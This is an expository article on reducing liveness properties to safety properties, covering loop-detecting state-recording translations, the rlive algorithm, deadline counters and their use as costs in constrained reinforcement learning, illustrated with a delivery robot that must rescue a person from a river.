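# Reducing liveness properties to safety properties for constrained reinforcement learning

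## Safety, liveness and constrained reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second signal, called a cost, and the agent has to collect as much reward as it can while keeping the cost within a limit. The cost usually represents some harm, such as a collision, a reactor overheating or a person being pushed off a bridge. Each of these harms happens at a definite moment, so the designer can assign the cost when it occurs.

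A safety property is a requirement whose violations each happen at an identifiable step. A liveness property, such as "whenever a person is in the water, someone eventually pulls them out", has no such step, because the rescue may still come however long the person has waited. Leslie Lamport introduced both terms in 1977 for proofs about concurrent programs. Reducing liveness to safety means building an altered model of the system in which entering a particular state represents the required event never coming. Researchers in program verification developed such constructions for checking hardware and software. They matter for constrained reinforcement learning because a designer can attach a cost to entering a state.

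### Traces and the two kinds of property

A trace is the infinite sequence of states $\sigma = s_0 s_1 s_2 \ldots$ that one run of a system produces. If the run stops, its last state repeats forever. A finite beginning $\sigma_i$ consists of the first $i$ states of the trace. Write $S$ for the set of states, $S^*$ for the set of finite sequences of states and $S^\omega$ for the set of infinite ones. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a property $\varphi$ simply as a set of traces, and $\sigma \models \varphi$ means that $\sigma$ belongs to the set. A safety property is then one for which, for every trace $\sigma$,

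$$\sigma \not\models \varphi \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i \;\forall \beta \in S^\omega:\ \sigma_i\beta \not\models \varphi.$$

If a trace violates the property, some finite beginning of it is already beyond repair, whatever continuation $\beta$ follows. A liveness property is one for which

$$\forall \alpha \in S^* \;\exists \beta \in S^\omega:\ \alpha\beta \models \varphi,$$

so that every finite beginning $\alpha$ has at least one continuation that satisfies the property.

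In *On Relative and Probabilistic Finite Counterability*, Kupferman and Vardi (2015) call an irreparable beginning a bad prefix and illustrate both definitions with traces of two letters, $a$ and $b$. "Only $a$, forever" is a safety property because any beginning that contains a $b$ is a bad prefix. "From some point on, only $a$" is a liveness property because any beginning followed by an endless run of $a$ satisfies it.

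Many properties are neither safety nor liveness properties. "The robot stays on the road until it reaches the depot" combines a safety requirement, that the robot not leave the road early, with a liveness requirement, that it eventually arrive. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property $\varphi$ is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof uses topology (the safety properties are the closed sets of a natural topology on traces, and the liveness properties are the dense sets), but the result can also be shown without it. Let $\bar\varphi$ be the set of traces all of whose finite beginnings have some continuation in $\varphi$. This is the smallest safety property that contains $\varphi$. Let $\lambda$ consist of every trace in $\varphi$ together with every trace outside $\bar\varphi$. The traces in both $\bar\varphi$ and $\lambda$ are then exactly those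 in $\varphi$. To see that $\lambda$ is a liveness property, consider any finite beginning. If it has a continuation in $\varphi$, that continuation is also in $\lambda$. If it has none, all its continuations lie outside $\bar\varphi$ and are therefore in $\lambda$.

This theorem does not by itself reduce liveness to safety. When $\varphi$ is a liveness property, every finite beginning has a continuation in $\varphi$, so the safety half of the split, $\bar\varphi$, is the set of all traces and forbids nothing. Intersecting several safety properties does not help either, since the result is again a safety property, and the only property that is both a safety and a liveness property is the trivial one, $S^\omega$. Liveness properties, however, can be intersected to give safety properties. If there are at least two states, every property is the intersection of two liveness properties.

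### The response requirement

Many of the eventual duties that one might want an agent to fulfil have the same form: whenever a condition $c$ holds, an event $e$ occurs then or later. This is the response requirement. In linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about traces, it reads

$$G(c \to F e),$$

where $G$ means "at every step from here on" and $F$ means "at this step or some later one". Alpern and Schneider discuss it under the name "leads-to" and classify it as a liveness property as long as $e$ can occur at all. To see why, take any finite beginning and append states in which $e$ holds, forever. Every earlier $c$ now has its $e$, and so does every later one.

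They also observe that a trace in which neither $c$ nor $e$ ever happens satisfies the requirement, but the same trace with a single $c$ added at the front violates it. So whether a given future is acceptable depends on whether some past $c$ is still unanswered, and any mechanism for response requirements has to store that one fact.

The reductions work with violations, so it helps to write out what a violation is. Negating the formula step by step gives

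$$\neg G(c \to F e) \;\equiv\; F\,\neg(c \to F e) \;\equiv\; F(c \wedge \neg F e) \;\equiv\; F(c \wedge G \neg e).$$

"Not always" becomes "at some point not", an implication fails only where its premise holds and its conclusion does not, and "not eventually $e$" is the same as "always not $e$". A violation therefore consists of a step at which $c$ holds, with $e$ never occurring from that step on. An observer can see $c$ hold, but no finite amount of observation can establish $G \neg e$, because it concerns the whole infinite future. Finite observation cannot establish that the property is satisfied either, because $c$ may hold again later without $e$ following.

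*Recognizing safety and liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1987) expresses the same distinction using Büchi automata. A Büchi automaton is a finite machine that reads a trace state by state and accepts it if the machine passes through certain marked states infinitely often. It can reject a trace because it has no transition for the next state it reads, which corresponds to a "bad thing" happening, or because it stops returning to its marked states, which corresponds to a "good thing" failing to happen. The response requirement needs only two machine states. The machine stays in a marked state, "idle", until it reads a $c$ without an $e$, then moves to an unmarked state, "waiting", and returns when it reads an $e$. It always has a transition, so it rejects only if it stays in "waiting" forever. The paper also links each kind of property to a kind of proof. A safety proof shows that some condition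 holds at every step, while a liveness proof needs a well-foundedness argument, typically based on a quantity that falls as the system approaches the event and cannot fall forever.

### Markov decision processes, costs and error states

In reinforcement learning, traces come from an agent acting in a Markov decision process (MDP), a tuple $(S, A, P, R, \mu, \gamma)$. $S$ and $A$ are the sets of states and actions, and $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The agent receives the reward $R(s, a, s')$ for that step, $\mu$ is the distribution of the first state, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state must include whatever matters about the past.

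A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of choosing each action in each state; it is the agent's strategy, and it is what learning changes. The usual measure of a policy is its expected discounted return,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r_0 + \gamma\, r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots\big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward for step $t$. This is the total reward that the policy collects on average, with later rewards counting for less when $\gamma$ is below 1.

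A constrained MDP (CMDP) adds a cost $C(s, a) \geq 0$, the price of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a budget $B$, the most that the agent may spend on average. The task is then

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t} C(s_t, a_t)\right] \leq B.$$

Definitions vary in their details. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sums the cost over a fixed number of steps and calls a policy feasible if the expected sum is below the threshold. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) allows several costs, each with its own limit.

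The budget limits an average, which affects what a reduction can guarantee. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes a controller that must keep a temperature below a maximum and incurs a high cost for exceeding it. The constraint keeps the expected cost low over many episodes, but the temperature can still exceed the maximum in a single episode. Similarly, *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a policy can respect its budget in expectation and still occasionally take an unsafe action.

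An error state $\bot$ is an extra state that the system enters when a violation is declared and never leaves:

$$P(\bot \mid \bot, a) = 1 \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

The error state $\bot$ permanently records that something has gone wrong. Suppose the step that enters $\bot$ has a cost of 1 and every other step has a cost of 0. A run can enter $\bot$ at most once, so its total cost is either 0 or 1, and the expected undiscounted total is the probability of ever reaching $\bot$. A budget of 0.01 then means that at most one run in a hundred, on average, may end in error. This works well for safety properties if the state includes enough memory to recognise a bad prefix. For a response requirement, it is difficult to find any moment that could count as entering $\bot$.

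### A person in the water who will not drown

Dargasz (2025) ran into this difficulty in a master's thesis at Saarland University, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*. The thesis develops agents that learn which facts are moral reasons for which obligations and then act on the obligations they infer. The test case is a delivery robot that carries a package from a northern shore to a southern one over a narrow bridge. Other people walk about in the same area, and some fall into the river. If the robot collides with someone on the bridge, it may push them in.

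In the basic version, people in the water drown unless the robot reaches them in time. Dargasz models this as a CMDP with two costs, one incurred when a person is pushed into the water and one when a person drowns. Setting both bounds to zero forbids both outcomes, but she notes that this may leave the robot with no permissible action in a dilemma, such as when someone standing on the bridge blocks the only quick way to a drowning person. A bound of zero on pushing and a small positive bound on drowning would prioritize avoiding direct harm.

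She then changes the example so that the person still cannot get out of the water alone but no longer drowns. The robot ought to pull them out, but has no deadline. If $c$ means "this person is in the water" and $e$ means "someone pulls this person out", the duty is $G(c \to F e)$. Each person needs a separate requirement, because otherwise rescuing one would fulfil the duty towards all the others. Since nobody drowns, the drowning cost is zero on every run, so a robot satisfies the constraint even if it delivers packages forever while the person treads water.

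Dargasz concludes from this that a CMDP, "at least the one introduced" in the thesis, cannot capture duties of this kind. She argues that safety constraints alone cannot enforce the duty, because no finite sequence of states violates it, and that enforcing it requires methods beyond safe reinforcement learning, the field concerned with keeping learning agents out of harmful states.

The classification of eventual rescue as a liveness property and not a safety property is certainly right, so no collection of safety constraints is equivalent to it. Over arbitrary traces, no rule can detect violations without also raising false alarms. Suppose a rule declares a violation after a finite beginning $\alpha$ of a run. Because the duty is a liveness property, $\alpha$ has a continuation in which the robot does rescue the person, and on that continuation the declaration was false. A rule that never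 makes a false declaration therefore never makes any, so it can't penalize a robot that ignores the person forever. Training in episodes doesn't avoid this problem, because an episode that ends with the person still in the water doesn't show whether a robot that keeps running once deployed would eventually rescue them.

But even if a duty is not equivalent to a safety constraint, safety constraints can still enforce it, because a stronger safety property can imply the duty. "Nobody stays in the water for more than twenty steps" is a safety property, and a robot that obeys it also pulls everyone out eventually. Dargasz comes close to this point later in the thesis, where she separates three duties that sound alike. Rescuing a person as quickly as possible is an optimisation task, rescuing them before they drown is a safety property, and rescuing them eventually is a liveness property. She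 observes that a robot that rescues people as quickly as possible also fulfils the duty to rescue them eventually, whereas a robot that attends only to the danger of drowning recognises no duty towards someone who is stuck but safe. However, a deadline also forbids some acceptable behaviour, such as a rescue on step twenty-one.

The argument about alarms also has a gap, which the exact reductions exploit. It allows $\alpha$ to continue in ways that the robot and its environment can never produce. Suppose the environment is deterministic and the robot always takes the same action in the same state. If a complete state then recurs while the person has been in the water throughout, the run will repeat that stretch forever, so a finite beginning proves that no rescue is coming. *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* (Henzinger, 1992) makes the general point that whether a property counts as safety or liveness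 depends on what one already assumes about the traces, for example that time keeps advancing. A requirement that is pure liveness over all conceivable traces may be much closer to safety over the traces that a particular system can generate.

A CMDP can also assign costs to things other than violations. Suppose the robot incurs a cost of 1 for every step that the person spends in the water, over an infinite run and without discounting. If the expected total is at most some finite $B$, then with probability 1 the total is finite and a person who falls in once comes out again. The constraint is stricter than the duty, because it rejects policies whose rescues are certain but slow on average, and it breaks down if people keep falling in forever. But it is an ordinary CMDP constraint, and it requires an event to happen eventually. Dargasz therefore needs the qualifier "the one introduced", because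 the claim holds for costs that register only drowning and pushing, but not for CMDPs in general.

The thesis's account of the scope of safe reinforcement learning is fair for most of the field. Much of the work on temporal-logic requirements concerns safety. A recent example is *RECREG* (2026), which enforces regular safety properties (roughly, those whose bad prefixes a finite automaton can recognise) with a shield, a component that blocks or replaces actions that would break a specification. Two exceptions appeared within months of the thesis. *Follow the STARs* (2025) presents shields for already trained policies that enforce every requirement a Büchi automaton can express, including liveness. It notes that shielding of this kind had remained largely unaddressed for liveness. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu,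 Goodall and colleagues, 2025) builds shields from a fragment of temporal logic that covers both safety and liveness. When the assumptions about the environment fail, the shield adapts to keep the liveness goals achievable, weakening them only where necessary.

"The robot never pushes anyone" and "nobody ever drowns" are both safety properties, but Dargasz points out in the thesis that the robot can satisfy the first by refraining from certain actions, while the second requires it to act. Avoiding an error state for "the rescue never comes" also requires action, because a robot that stands still will reach that state. So even after a perfect reduction, the learner must still discover how to carry out a rescue, and a method that only filters out dangerous single actions may not be enough.

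### Three tests for a reduction

Any construction that replaces $F(c \wedge G\neg e)$ by "the system reaches $\bot$" has to answer three questions.

1. Does every real violation reach the error state? The robot that delivers packages forever and leaves the person in the water must end up in $\bot$. The drowning cost fails here.
2. Does only a real violation reach it? A robot that takes a long way round and arrives in the end must not end up there. A twenty-step limit fails here.
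3. Can the learner observe it during a run? The signal has to depend on what has happened so far, meaning the states visited, the actions taken and whatever memory the designer has added. A cost charged at "the first step after which nobody will ever come" answers the first two questions perfectly and is useless for training, because no one can compute it from the run up to that step.

On arbitrary traces, a method can easily pass any two of these tests, but the argument about alarms shows that none can pass all three. An alarm that never rings passes the second and third, a deadline passes the first and third, and a cost charged with knowledge of the future passes the first and second. A reduction must therefore either use some fact about the system that produces the traces or fail one of the tests. The loop-detecting reduction uses such a fact when it treats a recurring state as proof that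 the waiting will never end, while the deadline reduction fails the second test.

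## Detecting that an event never occurs by finding a loop

In a system with finitely many states, every infinite run eventually revisits a state. If the event $e$ never occurs on a run, the part between two visits to the same state is a loop without $e$. The same transitions are available after the second visit, so the system could repeat this loop forever. Therefore, if a finite system can violate "$e$ eventually occurs", it can do so on a path made of a finite stem followed by a repeating loop, neither of which contains $e$. Verification researchers call such a path a lasso. A search can find a lasso in finitely many steps, even though the run it describes is infinite.

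*Liveness Checking as Safety Checking* (Biere, Artho and Schuppan, 2002) uses this observation to translate liveness properties into safety properties. The paper is about model checking, in which a program explores all the paths that a model of a hardware or software system allows and reports any path that breaks a requirement. To check safety properties, the program only has to compute which states the system can reach, and many industrial tools could do only that. Users of commercial tools usually had no access to the source code, so Biere and colleagues changed the model instead of the tool.

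### The state-recording translation

A reachability search considers states one at a time and does not keep the path that led to them. It therefore can't notice by itself that a state has come back, or that $e$ has been absent in the meantime. The translation puts this information into the state. Next to the original state $s$, the new model has

- a record $r$, which is either a copy of an earlier state or the symbol $\varnothing$ for "nothing recorded yet",
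- an event bit $x$, which is 1 if $e$ has occurred at some earlier step,
- a free input $\mathit{save}$, which may be 0 or 1 at any step.

At the start $r = \varnothing$ and $x = 0$. The original state moves exactly as before, and the additions follow two rules:

$$r_{i+1} = \begin{cases} s_i & \text{if } r_i = \varnothing \text{ and } \mathit{save}_i = 1,\\ r_i & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad x_{i+1} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } e \text{ holds in } s_i,\\ x_i & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

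The record can change only once, and the event bit can only go from 0 to 1. The liveness property "$e$ eventually occurs" then becomes the safety property

$$G(s = r \to x = 1).$$

Whenever the current state equals the recorded one, $e$ must already have occurred. Both additions lag one step behind the run, so a state never matches itself at the moment of recording. A match therefore means that the run has returned to the recorded state or stayed in it for a step, which is a loop of length one.

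The input $\mathit{save}$ represents a guess that the loop starts at the current state, since we can't know in advance whether that state will recur. A model checker explores both values of a free input at every step, so it tries every possible guess, and the translation works if one of them is right.

### Why the translation is exact

Biere and colleagues prove that the original system has a run without $e$ if and only if the translated system can reach a state with $s = r$ and $x = 0$.

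Suppose first that the original system has a run in which $e$ never occurs. Since there are finitely many states, there are steps $l \le k$ with $s_{k+1} = s_l$. Let $\mathit{save}$ be 1 at step $l$ and 0 before it. The record then holds $s_l$ from step $l+1$ onwards, so at step $k+1$ the current state equals the recorded one. The event bit is still 0 because $e$ has not occurred, so the safety property fails.

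For the other direction, suppose the translated system reaches a state with $s_{k+1} = r_{k+1}$ and $x_{k+1} = 0$. The record has changed only once, so it is a copy of the state at some step $l \le k$, and $s_{k+1} = s_l$. The event bit never returns to 0, so $e$ held at none of the steps $0, \ldots, k$. The original system can therefore run through $s_0, \ldots, s_k$ and then repeat $s_l, \ldots, s_k$ forever. Each transition in this run is legal, including the one from $s_k$ back to $s_l$, which the system already made when it reached $s_{k+1}$. The run is infinite, and $e$ never occurs in it.

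The construction needs a small change for a response requirement $G(c \to F e)$, because an $e$ that occurred before the last $c$ doesn't count. The waiting flag replaces the event bit, and is on from the moment $c$ holds until $e$ occurs. The model may record a state only while the flag is on, and it erases the record when the flag goes off. A violation is then $s = r$. The earlier proof still applies. If a request stays unanswered forever, the flag stays on from some step, and some state recurs after that step. Conversely, if a recorded state recurs before the flag has gone off, the system can repeat the steps in between and leave the request unanswered forever.

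### A robot in a corridor

Suppose a robot moves along a corridor of five cells beside a river, one cell left or right per step. A person in the water waits next to cell 5, and the robot can pull them out only from that cell. As in Dargasz's example, the person does not drown. They fall in while the robot is in cell 1. The robot then walks to cell 2 and keeps moving back and forth between cells 2 and 3.

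| Step | Cell | Waiting flag | Record if saved at step 1 | Record if saved at step 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | on | none | none |
| 1 | 2 | on | none | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | on | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | on | 2 (match: error) | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | on | | 1 |

Saving at step 1 leads to an error at step 3, but saving at step 0 never does, because cell 1 is on the stem and the robot doesn't return to it. A robot that walks straight from cell 1 to cell 5 and pulls the person out visits no cell twice, so no guess about when to save produces an error.

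With the flag off, the translated corridor has 5 states, one per cell, because there is nothing to record. With the flag on, each of the 5 cells can be paired with 6 possible records (none, or one of the five cells), for a total of $5 + 5 \times 6 = 35$ states. The cell equals the record in five of these, and merging those five into a single error state $\bot$ leaves 31. The general construction copies the whole state (cell and flag) and carries a separate bit, so it would use $2 \times 10 \times 11 = 220$ states.

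The saved copy of the state must include everything that affects what happens next. Suppose the robot has to fetch a rope from cell 1 before going to cell 5. It walks from cell 3 to cell 1, then back through cell 3 to cell 5. A monitor that records only the robot's cell raises a false alarm at the second visit to cell 3. If the state also includes whether the robot has the rope, the two visits differ and the monitor raises no alarm. The state must also include the robot's memory, because a controller that remembers the first visit may act differently on the second.

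### From a model checker to a single run

The theorem concerns what a system can do, and a robot whose policy isn't fixed can always ignore the person. Testing a trained robot therefore requires fixing its policy first, so that the model contains only the paths that policy produces. If the policy and environment are both deterministic, a state that recurs before any rescue shows that the robot will never rescue the person. During training, the robot also tries random actions, and the environment may be random too, so a state can recur by chance even if the robot later rescues the person.

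A second difficulty in training is how to set $\mathit{save}$. A model checker tries every guess, but a training run contains only one. If that guess falls on the stem, as in the last column of the table, the robot shuttles forever without reaching the error state. Even a guess on the loop can fail, because a learner that works on the product MDP sees the record as part of its state. If cell 3 is recorded, the learner can learn to avoid it and shuttle between cells 1 and 2 instead.

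For a fixed deterministic policy that does not take the record as input, a simple repair is to replace the record after 1, 2, 4, 8, … steps of waiting. Eventually the recorded state lies on the loop and is kept long enough for the run to return to it. Schuppan (2006), in *Liveness Checking as Safety Checking to Find Shortest Counterexamples*, mentions a related trick for finding a cycle in a linked list, which uses two pointers, one moving twice as fast as the other. In a simulator, two copies of the robot could serve as the pointers. Either method detects the loop without guessing, but it does so outside the state that the learner observes. The cost then depends on more than that state and the action, which a CMDP does not allow.

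### Fairness and other temporal requirements

Some loops should not count as violations. If another person blocks the only bridge forever, a robot waiting in front of it loops without ever making a rescue, and the designer may want to assume that the bridge keeps becoming free again. Such an assumption is a fairness constraint, which Biere and colleagues define as a set of states that the run must visit infinitely often. Their example has two tasks that each count from 0 to 7, only one of which can move at each step. Both tasks eventually reach 7, as long as neither has to wait forever for its turn.

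To handle $m$ fairness constraints, the translation adds $m$ bits. Each bit turns on when the run visits the corresponding set after the recording, and a match counts as an error only if all bits are on. Repeating the loop then visits every set infinitely often, so the violation is fair. The bits multiply the number of states by up to $2^m$, and Biere and colleagues consider the approach feasible only for a small number of constraints, at least for checkers that store states one by one. A counter that goes through the constraints in turn needs only about $\log_2 m$ bits, but it no longer guarantees the shortest counterexample.

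Fairness constraints also extend the method to all of linear temporal logic. One translates the negation of the requirement into a Büchi automaton, which accepts exactly the violating traces, and runs it alongside the system. A run violates the requirement if the automaton passes through its marked states infinitely often, which is a fairness constraint. Schuppan applies this to a response requirement for two tasks that compete for a resource only one may use at a time. If task 0 is trying to get the resource, it must eventually succeed.

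Whether a system passes can depend on the fairness assumptions. Schuppan discusses an alternative reduction by Ultes-Nitsche that uses a weaker notion of satisfaction. Under this notion, a violating run does not count if the system could still have met the requirement after every finite prefix of the run. A robot that ignores the person forever could have turned round at any step, so its neglect would not count as a violation. The state-recording translation uses the ordinary notion of satisfaction, under which the robot fails.

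### Cost and experiments

For an original system with $|S|$ states, the translated one has

$$2 \cdot |S| \cdot (|S| + 1)$$

states: the current state, the record (which has one extra value for "nothing recorded") and the event bit. A system with 1,000 states grows to about two million. In bits the increase looks smaller, since a state of $n$ bits becomes one of roughly $2n$. Schuppan describes the result as $|S|$ copies of the system that run in parallel, each with a different guess about where the loop starts. The number of reachable states also grows at most quadratically, and a counter that wraps round after $n$ steps shows that this growth can really occur.

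Model checkers can often handle the quadratic increase in states because they don't list states individually. Many use binary decision diagrams (BDDs), which are graphs that represent large sets of states compactly. A reinforcement learner that keeps a table of values has no such compact representation, so it has to visit each of the quadratically many combinations of state and record often enough to estimate its value.

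Biere and colleagues compared their translation with the standard liveness algorithm on artificial counters and on part of the FireWire standard for connecting multimedia devices. For a family of counters that can jump to the required value from any state in one step, the standard algorithm needed $n + 2$ rounds of search to verify a counter of size $n$, while the translated version needed five at every size. In the FireWire protocol, the devices on a bus elect a leader, and the liveness property is that the election ends. For four devices with two ports each, the translation cut the rounds of search from 129 to 36, but the time rose from 357 to 1,376 seconds because each round handled larger sets. Across the configurations, checking the correct protocol took up to six times as much time and memory with the translation as with the standard algorithm. The gap was smaller when the protocol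 contained a deliberate bug, at 12 seconds against 8 for three devices with two ports, for example.

These results suggest that the translation makes liveness checking possible with tools that lack it, though usually with some loss of speed. Another benefit is that if the checker explores states in order of their distance from the start, the first error it finds corresponds to a shortest possible lasso, which is easier for an engineer to understand. Biere, Heljanko and colleagues (2006), in *Linear Encodings of Bounded LTL Model Checking*, confirmed that the translation together with BDDs is an efficient way to find shortest counterexamples. In bounded model checking, which uses a solver for logical formulas to search for violations up to a fixed length, encodings designed for the purpose were more effective than the translation.

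### Searching for loops with repeated safety checks

Copying the whole state is wasteful if most states could never lie on a violating loop. *Avoiding the Shoals* (Xia, Cimatti and colleagues, 2024) presents rlive, an algorithm that builds the lasso piece by piece through a series of ordinary safety checks, without copying the state.

Rlive determines whether any run of a system can visit marked states infinitely often. Every requirement in linear temporal logic can be put into this form with a Büchi automaton that accepts the runs violating it. In the corridor, the marked states would be those in which the robot has still not answered a particular call for help.

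1. A safety check determines whether the system can reach a marked state from the start. If it can't, the requirement holds.
2. If the check finds a marked state $s_1$, another check looks for a marked state that is reachable from the successors of $s_1$, and so on. This produces a chain $s_1, s_2, s_3, \ldots$
3. If a marked state appears in the chain for the second time, the paths between its two appearances form a violating loop, and the search ends.
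4. If the chain can't be continued from some $s_n$, the safety checker supplies a proof in the form of a set of states. The set contains all successors of $s_n$, no transition leads out of it, and runs inside it can visit marked states only finitely often. Xia and colleagues call such a set a shoal. The algorithm excludes it from all further searches, goes back one step in the chain and tries another way.

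The search must end because the system is finite and each failure removes at least one marked state from consideration. It either finds a loop or runs out of marked states that could lie on one. An optional step excludes states whose successors all lie in shoals, without running a full safety check.

Xia and colleagues tested rlive on 223 liveness problems from the hardware model checking competitions of 2015 and 2017, allowing one hour and 8 GB of memory per problem. The table gives the results for several methods in the same tool, nuXmv. FAIR is an older algorithm that looks for a loop through one marked state at a time, and k-liveness bounds how many times a run can visit marked states.

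| Method | Solved | Requirement proved | Violation found |
|---|---|---|---|
| rlive | 159 | 66 | 93 |
| rlive without the look-ahead | 145 | 54 | 91 |
| k-liveness with bounded model checking | 146 | 61 | 85 |
| State-recording translation | 139 | 65 | 74 |
| FAIR | 66 | 29 | 37 |

Nearly all of rlive's lead over the state-recording translation comes from violations, of which it found 19 more. It proved 66 requirements and the translation proved 65, but not all the same ones. Run side by side, they would have proved 76 requirements and solved 172 problems in total. So the 2002 translation was still competitive for proving that an event always occurs, while rlive was better at finding runs on which it never does. Both need an explicit model of the transitions, which a reinforcement learner usually lacks. A designer who has a model could use either to check a policy after training.

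### Systems with infinitely many states

Only one of the proof's two directions requires a finite state space. In an infinite system, a recurrence without the event still gives a violating loop, but a violating run may never repeat a state. If the corridor has no end, the robot can walk away from the person forever and never visit a cell twice. The exact translation then reports no error, although the robot has failed. The same happens in a corridor of five cells if the state includes the time since the start, because no state can then repeat.

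*Liveness Checking as Safety Checking for Infinite State Spaces* (Schuppan and Biere, 2005) extends the translation to some kinds of infinite system, and Schuppan gives the constructions in detail. In each case, the model records a finite amount of information, enough to show that a stretch of the run can be repeated.

One kind is the pushdown system, a finite machine with a stack of unlimited height. For example, a robot might keep its tasks on a stack, with "rescue the person" at the bottom. To rescue the person it must fetch a rope, to fetch the rope it must charge its battery, to charge its battery it decides that it must fetch a rope, and so on. The stack grows forever, so no complete state recurs. Schuppan's construction records only the machine's control location and the top entry of the stack, and it marks the stack's current height. If the same location and top entry recur and the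 stack has never dropped below the mark, the entries underneath have not affected the steps in between, so the machine can repeat those steps on top of a taller stack.

Timed automata are finite machines with clocks that take real values. Because the machine can only compare its clocks with whole numbers, the construction records a clock region instead of exact readings. A region consists of the whole-number part of each clock up to the largest number that matters, whether each clock has a fractional part, and the order of the fractional parts. Two readings in the same region allow the same future behaviour, so the construction can detect a loop from a repeated region without needing an exact state to repeat. However, the number of regions grows faster than exponentially with the number of clocks.

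Schuppan also considers rows of arbitrarily many identical processes, such as a line of machines that pass a token to the right. Each row is finite and has ordinary loops, but there are infinitely many rows to check, and no algorithm can decide reachability for all such systems.

*Reducing Liveness to Safety in First-Order Logic* (Padon, Hoenicke and colleagues, 2018) addresses distributed protocols in which both the number of processes and the state of each process can be unbounded. Its translation compares the recorded state with the current state only on a finite set of elements, which it computes during the run from the elements touched so far. Two states that agree on this set may still differ elsewhere, so a match can be a false alarm. But every violation produces a match, so the absence of matches proves the liveness property. In an infinite system, an exact comparison of the two states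 gives no false alarms but can miss violations.

### Continuous robot states

A physical robot's position, heading and speed are real numbers. Even without noise, the robot can ignore the person forever and never repeat a state exactly. If it circles a pond and advances by one radian per step, it never returns to the same point, because a full circle is $2\pi$ radians and $\pi$ is irrational. Another robot might halve its distance to a wall at every step, so that it soon barely moves but still reaches a new position each time. With sensor noise, an exact repetition is so unlikely that a loop detector would in practice never report one. A computer stores these numbers with finite precision, so the state space is finite in principle, but it is far too large for the robot to repeat a state within any useful time.

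One remedy is to count two states as equal if they are within, say, five centimetres of each other. This catches the robot that circles the pond and the one that creeps towards the wall. It also wrongly flags a robot that approaches the person at one centimetre per step, since after one step it is still within five centimetres of the recorded position. Requiring the robot to leave that neighbourhood before a return counts would prevent this false alarm, but a robot that searches the bank in a slow spiral would still be flagged, because it comes back close to its earlier path on every lap even as it gets nearer to the person. A smaller tolerance reduces these false alarms but misses more real loops.

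The clock regions of timed automata also group many real values together, but they don't have this problem because readings in the same region have the same possible futures. Two robot positions five centimetres apart may lie on opposite sides of a wall, or one may be a step further along a path that leads to the rescue. Approximate matching therefore gives exact results only if the designer can divide the state space into finitely many classes whose members behave alike. For most robots nobody knows such a division, so the tolerance is a guess about how much progress the robot should make before it comes near an old position again.

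## Replacing "eventually" with a deadline

A loop detector has to recognise when a complete state recurs, which is hard for a robot whose position and speed are real numbers. With a deadline, the designer picks a number $k$ and treats a wait of more than $k$ steps after a request as a violation. The monitor then doesn't have to compare states, only check whether $c$ and $e$ hold and count steps.

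### The counter

Let $n_i$ be the number of consecutive steps, up to and including step $i$, for which the waiting flag has been on. It starts at 0 before the run begins and then follows the rule

$$n_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } e \text{ holds in } s_i,\\ n_{i-1} + 1 & \text{if } e \text{ does not hold, and } c \text{ holds in } s_i \text{ or } n_{i-1} > 0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

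The system enters the error state $\bot$ when $n_i = k+1$, so $e$ may occur at the same step as $c$ or at any of the next $k$ steps.

A second $c$ during the wait does not restart the count. If it did, a person who kept calling for help would keep postponing the deadline. One counter is enough for any number of open requests if the same event answers them all, because the oldest request has the earliest deadline.

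The counter takes the $k+2$ values from 0 to $k+1$, so the product MDP has up to $k+2$ times as many states as the original. Merging all the copies with $n = k+1$ into $\bot$ leaves $|S|(k+1)+1$ states. For the corridor of five cells and $k = 4$, this gives 26 states, compared with 31 for the loop-detecting reduction. But separate duties need separate counters. With three people who may each fall in and $k = 20$, the counters alone have $22^3 = 10{,}648$ combinations, compared with eight for three waiting flags.

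### What a deadline implies

Suppose a run never enters $\bot$, and $c$ holds at step $j$. If $e$ occurred at none of the steps $j, \ldots, j+k$, the counter would be at least 1 at step $j$ and would rise by 1 at every later step, so it would reach $k+1$ by step $j+k$. Since it never does, $e$ occurs within $k$ steps of $j$. This is true for every step where $c$ holds, so the run satisfies $G(c \to F e)$. The proof works for any system, including one that is infinite, random or unknown.

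The converse fails because a rescue may come one step too late, and a larger $k$ does not always help. If the first person in a run waits one step, the second two, the third three, and so on, everyone gets out of the water, but for any fixed $k$, someone waits more than $k$ steps.

### When a deadline loses nothing

A run can have ever longer waits only if the system can keep producing new situations. Suppose the system is finite and deterministic, and the robot follows a fixed memoryless policy, so its action depends only on the current state. Let $M$ be the number of states in which $e$ does not hold, and set $k = M$. If the counter reaches $M+1$, the run has passed through $M+1$ consecutive states without $e$. There are only $M$ such states, so at least one of them occurred twice. As with the loop detector, this repetition means that the run is in a loop and $e$ will never occur. With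 this $k$, a run enters the error state if and only if it violates the response requirement.

In the corridor, $e$ occurs when the robot arrives at cell 5, so $M = 4$. A robot that walks straight from cell 1 arrives at step 4 with the counter at 4, just meeting the deadline. A robot that shuttles between cells 2 and 3 enters $\bot$ at step 4, one step after a loop detector with the right guess would have detected the loop.

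The policy may also depend on the waiting flag, because the flag doesn't change during a wait, but it must not depend on the counter. A robot that can read the counter may act differently on its second visit to a cell, so it could deliver packages for $M + 100$ steps and then carry out the rescue. That policy satisfies the response requirement but violates the deadline $k = M$. Still, in a deterministic system this deadline never makes a feasible duty infeasible. If the robot can answer every request, it can do so each time along a path that visits no state twice, and such a path contains at most $M$ states without $e$.

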